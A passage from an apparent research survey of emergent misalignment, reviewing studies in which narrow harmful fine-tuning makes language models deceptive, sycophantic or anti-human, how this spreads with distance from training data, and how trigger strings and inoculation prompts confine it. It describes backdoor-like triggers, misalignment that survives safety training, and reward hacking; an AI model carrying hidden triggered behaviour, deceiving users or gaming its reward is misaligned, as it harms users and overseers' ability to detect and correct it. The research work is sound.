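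Rao and colleagues conclude that misalignment and realignment are both brittle and surface-level. Their evidence supports this better for realignment than for misalignment, because the initial misalignment appeared in their own runs before the longer answers entered training, so the difference in length can't have caused it. It is also unclear why length mattered so much. The model may have learned to treat length as a cue, giving cautious answers when writing at length and reckless ones when writing briefly. The experiment used one base model and mainly one dataset, although the group reports similar trends for medical advice.

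They also tried StrongREJECT, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, and saw no strong signal of misalignment. They came to think of emergent misalignment as giving harmful answers to innocent questions, which need not make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Other researchers use the term for both behaviors.

### Eight behaviours instead of one

Domingues and colleagues do include both, but they score them separately. Their benchmark, EMERGE, scores answers on eight behaviours rather than on misalignment in general: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each behaviour has its own rubric and roughly 400 test prompts from existing benchmarks, 3,202 in total.

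They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on thirteen datasets each. Some of the datasets are narrow, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, careers or money. Others contain openly malicious, sycophantic or fabricated answers on many subjects. For twelve of the thirteen, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The control for insecure code is a dataset of secure code that shares fewer than 5% of the prompts.

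Before scoring a model, they removed every test prompt whose subject appeared in its training data. A model trained on insecure code was therefore not tested on requests for malware, and one trained on wrong science was not tested on most of the CBRN prompts. If fewer than 100 prompts remained for a behaviour, they left that behaviour out of the model's score. They also left out sycophancy for models trained to be sycophantic and hallucination for models trained to hallucinate, because those results would only show that training had worked.

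The overall score is the average of the headroom-adjusted rises described earlier across the remaining behaviours. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the largest possible rise. Averaging prevents a longer list of behaviours from inflating the score, but the choice of behaviours can still affect it.

The table gives the average profile of five of the models over the thirteen datasets.

| Behaviour | Ministral-3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
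|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Hallucination | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Abusive content | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous content | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
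| CBRN | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| **Overall score** | **0.57** | **0.31** | **0.24** | **0.22** | **0.08** |

In Llama-3.3-70B, misalignment is broad in the ordinary sense, since all eight behaviours rose. In Gemma-4-31B, most of the change is in deception. Gemma's eight figures average 0.07, but only 0.02 without deception, while Llama's average falls only from 0.29 to 0.27. Whether Gemma counts as broadly misaligned therefore depends largely on whether the benchmark includes deception.

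The headroom adjustment also makes Gemma-4's rise in deception look larger. In raw points, deception rose less than twice as much as anti-human sentiment, but after the adjustment it rose more than six times as much.

The deception test uses prompts from a benchmark called MASK. Gupta and colleagues argue that MASK's reliance on role-play makes deception hard to distinguish from following instructions. A model that had become more willing to play its assigned part could score as more deceptive without any broader change in its honesty.

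### Equal rates, different behaviour

The eight standard questions yield only one rate, so they can't show such differences. Domingues and colleagues asked all 104 fine-tuned models those questions and compared the results with the eight-behaviour profiles.

The single rate is a good measure of how much a model changed. Its rank correlation with the overall EMERGE score was 0.84 with eight questions and 0.90 with an extended set of 56. Eight questions can therefore give a reasonable rough estimate of how badly a fine-tuning run has gone.

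The rate is much less informative about what changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with matching rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with about 0.07 expected from sampling noise alone. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the largest difference was usually in deception. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had found that training on insecure code tended to produce attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while training on wrong advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

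Models can also shift substantially while scoring low on the standard questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code and training on wrong mathematics each produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions. Yet the insecure-code models shifted by 0.18 on discrimination, and the mathematics models by 0.31 on deception. Training on wrong financial advice produced a slightly higher rate on the standard questions than training on sycophantic answers, although the sycophantic answers caused more than twice the overall shift on EMERGE. The two tests ranked about a fifth of all dataset pairs in opposite orders.

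Profiles differed most when rates were low or moderate, as they were for 86 of the 104 models. At the highest rates they looked more alike, perhaps because a model that misbehaves in most of its answers has little room for a distinctive pattern. The comparison also isn't entirely fair to the standard questions, because Domingues and colleagues asked these only after fine-tuning and so compared a rate after training with a change caused by training.

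These results make it risky to treat "misalignment" as a single trait when comparing it with others. Two studies of different models could both find that misalignment spreads to 10% of distant answers, even if one measured mostly deception and the other mostly discrimination. An average of the two would describe neither model well. A comparison with styles would be clearer if it named the behaviour, for example by measuring how often deception and writing in capitals each appear at the same distance from the training data.

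Even the eight behaviours may be too coarse. Sycophancy rose by 0.25 on questions where the user mentions a political affiliation and by 0.13 where the user asserts a wrong answer. When the user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, the change was 0.005, indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who used only one of these tests could report that sycophancy spreads widely or that it doesn't spread at all, depending on which one. The other seven behaviours were more uniform, each shifting in the same direction on every group of prompts.

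### One trait with exceptions, or models that change easily?

Different profiles are compatible with a strong common element. To measure it, Domingues and colleagues calculated the effective dimensionality of the shifts, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them. They used the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

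where each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If all eight behaviours always moved together, $d$ would be 1. If they moved independently and varied equally, it would be 8.

The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the group shuffled the behaviour labels to remove any real correlation. One direction accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours contributed to it positively. A second direction, mostly deception, accounted for 9.8%, and a third, mostly CBRN, for 4.1%. Using raw changes instead of headroom-adjusted ones gave 1.67, so the adjustment didn't create the pattern.

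This evidence for a single trait with two partial exceptions is weaker than it looks because of a step in the calculation. Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average profile so that differences between datasets would not distort the correlations. This left the variation among the eight models trained on the same data. The common direction therefore shows that if a model shifts more than its peers in one behaviour, it tends to shift more in the others.

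That leaves open the possibility, raised earlier, that some models change more easily than others. Ministral-3-14B changed a lot on nearly everything, while Qwen3.8-27B, which supplies an eighth of the data, scored almost exactly zero on all eight behaviours. The group trained small add-on matrices rather than the full weights, and suspects that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed because, in 48 of its 64 layers, those matrices didn't touch the part that combines information across words. Including one model that hardly changes and one that changes on nearly everything will make any set of behaviours appear to rise and fall together.

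EMERGE includes no harmless traits that could distinguish this explanation from one based on a shared misaligned disposition. A factor analysis discussed later covers a wider range of traits, the 24 that Hunter and colleagues trained.

Judging errors might also explain the exceptions. Deception and CBRN are the two behaviours on which both judges agreed least with a human annotator. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two judges scored 0.44 and 0.36 for deception and about 0.30 each for CBRN, against an average of around 0.6 across all eight behaviours. These scores are based on only about 22 answers per behaviour. Still, if the judges systematically misread deception, it would seem to follow its own pattern even if the models' dishonesty rose in step with the other behaviours.

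### What the controls leave standing

An effect remains after these corrections. In EMERGE, the control models, trained on good answers, had an average shift of −0.023, while the models trained on bad answers averaged 0.233. Nearly all the controls used the same training prompts and settings as the models trained on bad answers, and they answered the same test prompts, so the gap can't be explained by the subject of the training data, the test prompts, or fine-tuning itself. One control, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, did shift substantially, by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Its training prompts differed from those in the insecure-code data, so some of that model's apparent EM may come from training on code of any kind.

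The controls are also evidence against the idea that deception rose only because the models became more willing to role-play. The deception score rose by 0.43 after training on bad answers and fell by 0.11 after training on good ones. If fine-tuning in general made models more compliant with MASK's role-play, the score should have risen in both cases. But EMERGE can't rule out that training on bad answers, unlike training on good ones, makes models more compliant.

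Loss of capability explains little of the shift. Hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination are the behaviours where a less capable model might score badly by getting answers wrong. Across all runs, the correlation between a model's loss of capability and its shift on each of these behaviours was weak, at most 0.27 in absolute value. Models trained on bad answers lost 1.4 percentage points on standard capability tests, while the controls gained 0.1. Ministral-3-14B is again a partial exception, as it lost 6.7 points and had the largest misalignment score of the eight models.

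The controls consist of conventional good answers, most of which the models would probably have given anyway, so they don't test the effect of training on data that is strange but harmless. The collection released with EMERGE contains the aesthetic and scatological datasets, but neither is among the thirteen that Domingues and colleagues ran. Running them would show whether Gupta and colleagues' 5.88% reflects a change in particular behaviours or a general loosening that the usual judge happens to penalize.

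Anti-human sentiment is the most useful of the eight behaviours for the argument about trait breadth because it is fairly narrow. Models express it by agreeing with statements such as that an AI should acquire power or escape human monitoring. They almost never did so before training. Afterward the behaviour rose by 0.23 on average, and by between 0.21 and 0.27 in each of its six groups of statements. This figure covers only one behaviour, so a broad definition of misalignment can't explain it.

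Evaluation distance is harder to rule out. Domingues and colleagues filtered test prompts by subject but never removed prompts labelled "other", which had no clear subject. All the prompts for anti-human sentiment, abusive content and discrimination have that label, as do 1,475 of the 4,681 examples in the openly malicious training set. For models trained on that set, some of the supposedly distant prompts may have been quite close to the training data.

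The datasets also differ in breadth. The sycophantic and fabricated answers each cover at least nine subjects, and the models trained on them had average shifts of 0.33 and 0.31. Wrong financial advice, which stays within one subject, produced an average shift under 0.16. Part of that gap comes from scoring, because the filter removed CBRN prompts, which had small shifts everywhere, from the scores for the broader datasets. But some of the breadth in the 0.233 average was probably in the training data, so the figure for financial advice is the better guide to how far misalignment spreads from narrow training data.

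## How does misalignment fall off as test questions move away from the training data?

Domingues and colleagues counted a test prompt as distant if its subject did not appear in the training data. Subject labels are easy to apply, but they don't show how distant a prompt is. If the training data is bad medical advice, a question about savings and a request to sort a list in Python count as equally distant.

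Text similarity gives a finer measure of how far a test question is from the training data. A sentence encoder is a small model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, with similar vectors for passages with similar meanings. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used such vectors to remove near-duplicates from their data, dropping any example whose similarity to one they had kept was above 0.92. However, the encoder may not group texts the way the fine-tuned model does.

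Researchers can avoid this by using the model's own activations, the vectors it computes at each layer as it reads a prompt. Let $a(x)$ be the activation at the last token of test prompt $x$, and let $c$ be the average activation over all the training prompts. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{a(x)\cdot c}{\lVert a(x)\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Both vectors come from the model before the harmful fine-tuning, so a researcher can calculate the distance first and then see whether it predicts the training's effects.

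### A gradient across 822 prompts

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Mingxuan Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago applied this measure to twelve fine-tuned models. They started with six open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters and trained each on one or more of four datasets: insecure code and the harmful medical, financial and sports advice.

The test questions came from 2,000 random prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. A small model answered each one under an "evil" system prompt, and only the 822 prompts that drew a clearly harmful answer stayed in the test. This removed most questions that leave no room for a harmful answer, such as one about photosynthesis.

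Each fine-tuned model answered every prompt once, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues then sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20, and averaged the scores in each bin. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across the twelve models. A correlation of −1 would mean that the average score fell with each more distant bin, and 0 would mean no relation. The average correlation was −0.07 before the harmful training, so the pattern was not simply due to distant prompts being less likely to elicit harmful answers in the first place.

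The correlation of −0.73 describes bins, and averaging 20 prompts removes much of the scatter between them, as averaging did for the children's honesty tests. If distance and harm correlate at $r$ for single prompts, and the remaining scatter is independent from prompt to prompt, the correlation for bins of 20 is roughly

$$r_{\text{bins}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/20}}$$

If distance and harmfulness had a correlation of only 0.23 in magnitude across single prompts, the correlation across bins of prompts would be 0.73. On that estimate, distance accounts for about 5% of the variation between individual answers. It can therefore predict how harmful the answers to a group of questions will be much better than it predicts the answer to any one question.

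Spearman's measure also doesn't reflect how large the fall is. A trait that dropped steadily from 90 to 80 between the nearest and farthest bins would score −1, and so would one that dropped steadily from 90 to 0.

Li and colleagues also report, for each fine-tuned model, whichever of its dozens of layers has the strongest correlation, which must inflate the average somewhat. The correlation was negative across many layers, though, so this choice affects how strong it is more than whether it exists. The −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning comes from the same settings, so no layer was chosen to suit those models.

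In one model, Gemma-3-27B, trained on insecure code, harm showed the usual decline with cosine distance from the training data but appeared to increase with straight-line distance. The model's activations for different prompts point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length, which cosine distance ignores. This is a reasonable argument for using cosine, but it also means that whether two questions are equally distant from the training data depends on the measure.

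GPT-5.4 was a moderately reliable judge, with scores that correlated at 0.60 with a human's on 200 answers and at the same average level with those of two other language models on 1,000 answers. Random scoring errors would make a gradient harder to detect rather than create one. But if GPT-5.4 scored answers resembling advice more harshly, that could create a gradient, because advice-like prompts lie close to the advice datasets. The scores from before training are some evidence against this, because they also varied, sometimes by more than 20 points, but not with distance.

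### Open-ended questions

Open-ended prompts, such as a request for a poem, give a model more ways to do harm than narrow ones, such as a request to translate a sentence. If open-ended prompts are also closer to the training data, misalignment could fall with distance because the more distant prompts are less open-ended.

Li and colleagues checked whether open-ended prompts were nearer to the training data by having GPT-5.4 rate how much freedom each prompt left the answerer. They found no strong tendency for insecure code but a strong one for all three advice datasets, perhaps because the training prompts in those datasets were themselves open requests for advice.

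Eight of the twelve models were trained on advice, and for these it isn't clear how much of the gradient is due to distance. The lack of a gradient before training doesn't settle this, because openness might start to matter only once a model has learned to give harmful answers. Comparing near and far prompts with the same openness rating would help to separate the effects of distance and openness. The four models trained on insecure code are better evidence, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.86 on the full set of 2,000 prompts.

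### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues suspected that the advice datasets cause more misalignment than insecure code partly because they look more like the test questions. So they rewrote the training data in a different format while trying to keep the content the same. They turned a question about donating blood after starting new supplements into a programming task with a field for whether the donor takes supplements. A stated liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, from the dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, became the output of a function called `preferred_music_style()`. They also turned insecure programs into questions about programming, with answers that recommended the flawed code.

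Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues say that the advice format caused significantly more misalignment than the code format, as we would expect if distance from the test questions mattered. But they also describe drops both when code was rewritten as advice and when advice was rewritten as code. If insecure code did cause less misalignment after being rewritten as advice, distance can't explain that drop, because the rewriting brought the data closer to the test questions.

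Even the drop in misalignment from advice to code has another possible explanation, because rewriting the advice as code could have made the harm harder to recognise as well as moving the data further from the test. Telling a worried donor something false plainly mistreats a person, while a wrong rule in an eligibility function may look like a bug.

Differences in training format complicate comparisons between traits, whichever explanation is right. Tan and colleagues taught their two styles through mathematics problems, while Turner and colleagues taught harmful behaviour through advice, which is closer in format to the open test questions. A gap between such results could come partly from this difference in format, since format alone appears able to halve a misalignment rate.

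### Changes too small for distance to predict

Distance from the training data predicted misalignment less well when the wording of a question changed but its meaning didn't. For each of the eight standard questions, Li and colleagues made 200 versions with random tokens added at the end, and sampled 30 answers to each version. The average harm score varied widely between versions of the same question, with a typical spread of 52 to 74 points depending on the model.

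Distance from the training data barely predicted which versions of a question would get the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm was between −0.06 and −0.12 in the three models tested. For 100 paraphrases of each question, the correlations were −0.23, −0.03 and +0.07.

A measure that also used direction correlated more strongly with harm. Li and colleagues took each activation's position relative to the centre of the training data, and used the harm scores from the 822 prompts to find the direction in which harm increased most. Position along this direction correlated with harm at 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases and 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens. Two prompts equally far from the centre can therefore differ in how harmful their answers are, because they lie on different sides of it. However, this measure was fitted to the harm scores themselves, so it isn't really a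 measure of distance.

Prompt length can also change the results. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* uses Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to examine a disagreement about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents EM. Much of the disagreement came from the standard test, because longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment. Rao and colleagues, whose own results depended on the length of the training answers, recommend that future tests control for length and for the make-up of the training data.

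Asking each question in only one wording is therefore a weak way to compare traits. If one group tests a value with eight questions and another tests a style with eight different ones, differences in wording alone could produce a large gap between their results, even when the two sets are equally far from the training data. Averaging over many versions of each question would reduce this risk.

### Task and subject

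We can't tell from distance in activation space which features of a prompt make it near to or far from the training data. Askin and colleagues separated two such features, subject and task, by building a dataset with three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). Each of the twelve combinations had 4,100 training prompts, each with a good and a harmful reply. A harmful summary, for instance, turns a warning about holding too much of one company's stock into an endorsement of it.

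They trained three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the harmful replies for one combination of task and subject at a time, then tested each trained model on all twelve combinations. Misalignment usually spread further to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. Models trained on advice also misbehaved when tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both tasks let a model tell the user what to do.

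The training task also affected overall misalignment more than the training subject did. For OLMo-3-7B, the average rate over all twelve test combinations ranged from 24% after training on summaries to 63% after training on tutoring. When Askin and colleagues grouped the same models by training subject, the averages were all between 45% and 48%. The figure for summaries may be low partly because they loosened the filter for that task, which let in examples that were less harmful. Without summaries, the range is still 47% to 63%.

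The table shows the misalignment rates for one part of this pattern, measured in Llama-3.1-8B models trained to imitate a misaligned model's predictions on harmless prompts. Askin and colleagues found that these models show the same pattern as the model they imitate, usually with lower misalignment rates.

| Harmful training of the copied model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Medical summaries | Financial critique |
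|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 85.8% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 42.2% |
| Medical summaries | 26.2% | 18.8% | 30.8% | 6.5% |
| Financial critique | 31.3% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 65.5% |

In the first row, the rate is 63.5% when the subject changes from medicine to finance, but 18.0% when the subject stays the same and the task changes to summaries. Subject still matters, since the model in the last row gave bad advice more often about finance than about medicine.

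Training on harmful medical summaries produced a misalignment rate of only 30.8% on medical summaries, about the same as the 31.0% from training on financial critique, which shares neither the subject nor the task. A summary has to follow the passage it summarises, so it leaves less room for harm than advice does. This may partly explain why misalignment appears to fall from advice to summaries.

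Askin and colleagues call the room a prompt leaves for a misaligned answer its "EM surface". They had a language model rate it as low, medium or high for 240 prompts on 29 subjects, without seeing any answers. It rated "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" high and a request to check a grandmother's cooking rules low. After harmful training, models generally gave more misaligned answers to prompts with higher ratings. The set had equal numbers of prompts at each rating for every task, and misalignment still tended to be highest on the task used in training. But the rating has only three levels, so a summary prompt rated high could easily leave less room for misalignment than a request for advice rated high.

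### An experiment without values

Askin and colleagues also built an artificial version of their experiment so they could set the similarity of subjects and tasks exactly. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on sequences of meaningless tokens. Each subject determined which patterns of tokens occurred and how likely one pattern was to follow another. Each task was a rule for selecting part of the sequence as the answer, and it allowed two answers, such as the last item and the first.

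The model was first trained to give one type of answer everywhere, then trained to give the other type for a single task in a single subject. In one experiment, the second type of answer became 84 to 93 percentage points more common on the same task in all five subjects, including one with almost nothing in common with the training subject. On the other five tasks, the rise ranged from about 0 to 78 points and was larger for tasks with a selection rule similar to that of the training task. In another experiment, with graded similarities, changing the task also reduced the spread more than changing the subject did.

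This result doesn't involve values, since neither type of answer is harmful and Askin and colleagues chose which one to call "misaligned". The change still spread across subjects and fell off as the task changed, much as the effect of training on harmful advice does, so a trait doesn't need to be a value to spread in this pattern.

The small model had seen both types of answer during its initial training, so fine-tuning only had to bring back something it already knew. Across six tasks, the switch spread to more subjects when the model had learned the task well. This spread may depend on what a model learned before fine-tuning as well as on how far the test questions are from the training data. It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models trained on ordinary text.

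### Overlap between training and test prompts

The correlation with distance doesn't explain how training on one prompt changes the response to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked at an intermediate step, the change in the model's activations. They started by finding the 128 main directions along which the training prompts differed from one another before fine-tuning. For each test prompt, they then calculated how much of its activation lay along those directions:

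$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert \text{part of } (a - \mu) \text{ along the training directions} \rVert}{\lVert a - \mu \rVert}$$

Here $a$ is the test prompt's activation and $\mu$ is the average activation of the training prompts. An overlap of 1 means the test prompt differs from this average only in ways that the training prompts also differ from it.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and measured how far each prompt's activation moved. The activations of test prompts with higher overlap moved more like those of the training prompts. Overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% when they replaced the training directions with random ones.

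The 84% is the average of three combinations of model, training data and test questions, measured at the last token of the prompt in layer 32 of 64. At the final layer it was 26%, and averaging over all the tokens in layer 32 gave 25%. All the models were versions of Qwen 32B. More importantly, the result only measures movement in the activations, and a test prompt's activations could move in the same way as those of the training prompts without the answer becoming harmful.

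In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues used only each test prompt's activation before the harmful training to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. Their predictions explained between 22 and 52% of the variation. This is much more than the rough 5% estimated above for distance alone, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers averaged at least 50 answers to each question and used 150 features of the activation rather than one. Their predictions also didn't use distance from the training data, and probably reflected in part how much opportunity each question gave for a harmful answer.

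### Comparing a value with a style

Li and colleagues' results imply that misalignment extends to questions far from the training data but appears less there than on nearer ones. Comparing misalignment with a style is therefore meaningful only if both are tested at the same distances from their training data. That comparison would show which trait declines more slowly.

Li and colleagues did not run this analysis on a style, so it cannot show whether values decline more slowly than styles. They trained on aesthetic preferences in their format experiment, but scored the answers for misalignment rather than for how often the odd tastes appeared. Repeating the analysis for capitals and comparing correlations would not answer the question either, because a correlation doesn't measure how steep the decline is. Another group would need to compare the rates at each distance.

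Two training sets are equally far from every test prompt if they contain the same prompts and differ only in the replies, because the distance formula uses only the prompts. Askin and colleagues used the same prompts for their good and harmful replies. A researcher could add a third set that pairs those prompts with harmless replies in capitals, train a model on each set, and plot harmfulness and use of capitals against the same distances. The test prompts would need to allow both harmful replies and replies in capitals, as the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts probably do.

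The traits would also need to be equally strong near the training data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a trained behaviour appears outside the training domain closely tracks its rate inside. When the whole model was fine-tuned, a straight line accounted for 97% of the variation, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. If a style appears in 95% of near answers and a value in 60%, the style may well appear more often on distant questions simply because the model learned it more thoroughly.

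Distance can also describe the training context, not just the test questions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares system prompts by their distance from a model's default persona, the character it has without special instructions. For four behaviours in two models, behaviour learned under a more distant system prompt generalised less widely. The paper uses distance to rank training contexts, not to estimate how far a given behaviour will spread.

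## How much does misalignment leak when the training cue is absent?

Suppose a model trained on insecure code misbehaves more on code-like questions than on ordinary ones. This may be because the code-like questions contain a cue, or because they are closer to the training data. When every training example is about code, researchers can't tell these explanations apart. They can separate them by adding an artificial cue to the training prompts, such as an odd string of characters, and asking the same questions with and without it. The subject and task stay fixed, so any difference comes from the cue.

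### The same questions with and without a trigger

Betley's group included an experiment with a training cue in the original work on emergent misalignment, and Tan and colleagues later built a version with 12,000 coding examples. In half of the examples, the user's message contained a trigger string and the code was insecure. In the other half, there was no trigger and the code was secure. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and aligned answers when it was absent, so its leakage was close to zero.

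That training set contains examples of good behaviour without the trigger, so leakage may be low because the model learned directly from the contrast. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) removed the good examples and trained models only on harmful advice about medicine, sport or finance. Each user message ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and each harmful answer did so. Saxena then asked the eight standard questions with and without the tag instruction. The last column of the table gives leakage, assuming the models were never misaligned before training.

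| Harmful advice | Model | With the tag instruction | Without it | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| Medical | Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| Sports | Qwen 2.5 14B | 25.0% | 2.5% | 0.10 |
| Sports | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.75% | 1.25% | 0.14 |
| Sports | Gemma 3 12B | 26.25% | 2.5% | 0.10 |
| Financial | Qwen 2.5 14B | 40.0% | 16.25% | 0.41 |
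| Financial | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.25% | 13.75% | 0.65 |
| Financial | Gemma 3 12B | 32.5% | 6.25% | 0.19 |

Training on bad medical advice produced almost no misalignment without the tag instruction, even though the training included no good answers. With the instruction, misalignment rates were about as high as the 9.5 to 23.5% that Saxena found after training on medical advice without tags. The tags therefore affected when misalignment appeared much more than its rate.

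Financial advice leaked more in all three models. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are so common in general knowledge that a model can't easily confine bad financial advice to one context. A simpler explanation is that one of the eight test questions asks how to make a quick buck, which is close to the financial training data. Each question supplies an eighth of the answers, so a model that always answered that question badly, and no others, would score 12.5%. This could account for all of Gemma's 6.25% and most of the other two rates. Separate rates for each question would show whether it does.

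The sports and finance figures may also be less precise than they look. Saxena describes sampling 400 answers for each rate, but every rate for these two subjects is a multiple of 1.25 percentage points, as it would be with 80 answers. If there were only 80, the leakage of 0.14 for Llama on sports comes from one misaligned answer without the tags and seven with them.

Saxena concludes that good examples play no role in containing misalignment, which fits the medical results but not the financial ones. Adding a fifth as many good examples as bad ones to the financial data cut the misalignment rate without the tags from 16.25% to 2.5% in Qwen, from 13.75% to 6.25% in Llama and from 6.25% to zero in Gemma. Contrasting examples in the training data seem to help when the cue alone doesn't contain the misalignment.

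Rewording the cue did not remove its effect. In Qwen, the original tag instruction gave 21.8% misaligned answers in this test, and two rewordings gave 11.2% and 10.0%. In another experiment, Saxena trained the model to begin its harmful answers with "it looks like a duck". Asking it to begin with "it quacks like a duck" gave 23.8% misaligned answers, against 17.5% for the original phrase. Saxena takes these results as evidence that the model responds to the meaning of the cue. But both rewordings of the tag instruction kept the tags, and every duck phrase kept the word "duck", so the model could have been responding to a few familiar tokens.

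Some artificial cues don't confine misalignment to the prompts that include them. When Tan and colleagues put a meaningless string in the system prompt of every insecure-code example, the model was still misaligned when the string was absent. Saxena's tags may have worked better because they also appeared in the answers, so the model had to write in a different format whenever it gave harmful advice.

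### Cues that come with the data

Most training data has no planted trigger, but its examples still share features that can act as one. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the misalignment rate of GPT-4o trained on insecure code rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context. If we treat the coding context as the cue, leakage is 20/65, or about 0.31. This ratio mixes the effect of the cue with the effect of distance from the training data, because prompts that look like code are also closer to that data.

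Leakage was much lower when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rates were below 2.1% and 43.3%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives leakage below 0.02 for GPT-4o and below 0.05 for GPT-4.1. The Python prompt differs from the prompts behind the 65% figure, so we can't say exactly how much of the fall from 0.31 came from the chat data.

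The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Asking how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry" gave 4.3%, and a question about a seafood dinner party gave 1.4%. These rates are low, but the bad answers went beyond poisonous recipes. Misalignment can therefore spread beyond the trained behavior and still appear only when a prompt relates to fish or the sea.

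Misalignment was much weaker when training on good answers followed training on bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Across three training runs of 800 answers each, that is roughly ten misaligned answers with the prompt and one without, mostly from two of the eight questions. The result shows that some conditional misalignment can survive further training, but the rates are too low to give a useful estimate of leakage.

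More misalignment can remain when training is realistic. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). After safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions instead of answering one question.

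An average over questions can also hide how the cue's effect differs between them. As Dubiński and colleagues raised the share of insecure code in the mixture, the average misalignment rate under the Python prompt rose steadily. But on the question that offers the model one wish, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They repeated the training with six random seeds at three of the mixtures and found the same peak, so it was unlikely to be noise. Two groups testing different questions could therefore disagree about whether more bad data makes conditional misalignment worse.

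### When the cue is an inoculation prompt

An inoculation prompt is a training cue that describes the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues used a prompt about a malicious, evil assistant while training separate models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular aesthetic preferences. Once they removed the prompt, all of these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. But the insecure-code models became misaligned again when given the prompt "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for broad misalignment. They could not explain this result.

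Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models in this way and found that even more innocent prompts had the same effect. System prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers, and the highest rate across all the prompts was about 31%. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code, so the wording alone did not cause it.

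Calculating leakage for an inoculated model requires a change to the formula. A prompt that asks for malice may produce some in a model that has had no harmful training, whereas an arbitrary trigger string should not. The rate with the cue therefore needs its own baseline:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{after training, no cue} - \text{before training, no cue}}{\text{after training, with cue} - \text{before training, with cue}}$$

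The baseline correction can be large. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) asked Qwen and Gemma models that had not been fine-tuned to express unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge marked 19.2% and 17.0% of their answers to the standard questions as misaligned. Fine-tuned models had lower misalignment rates under the same request. Without a separate baseline, all of that misalignment would count as something the models had learned to show when the cue is present, and leakage would look lower than it was.

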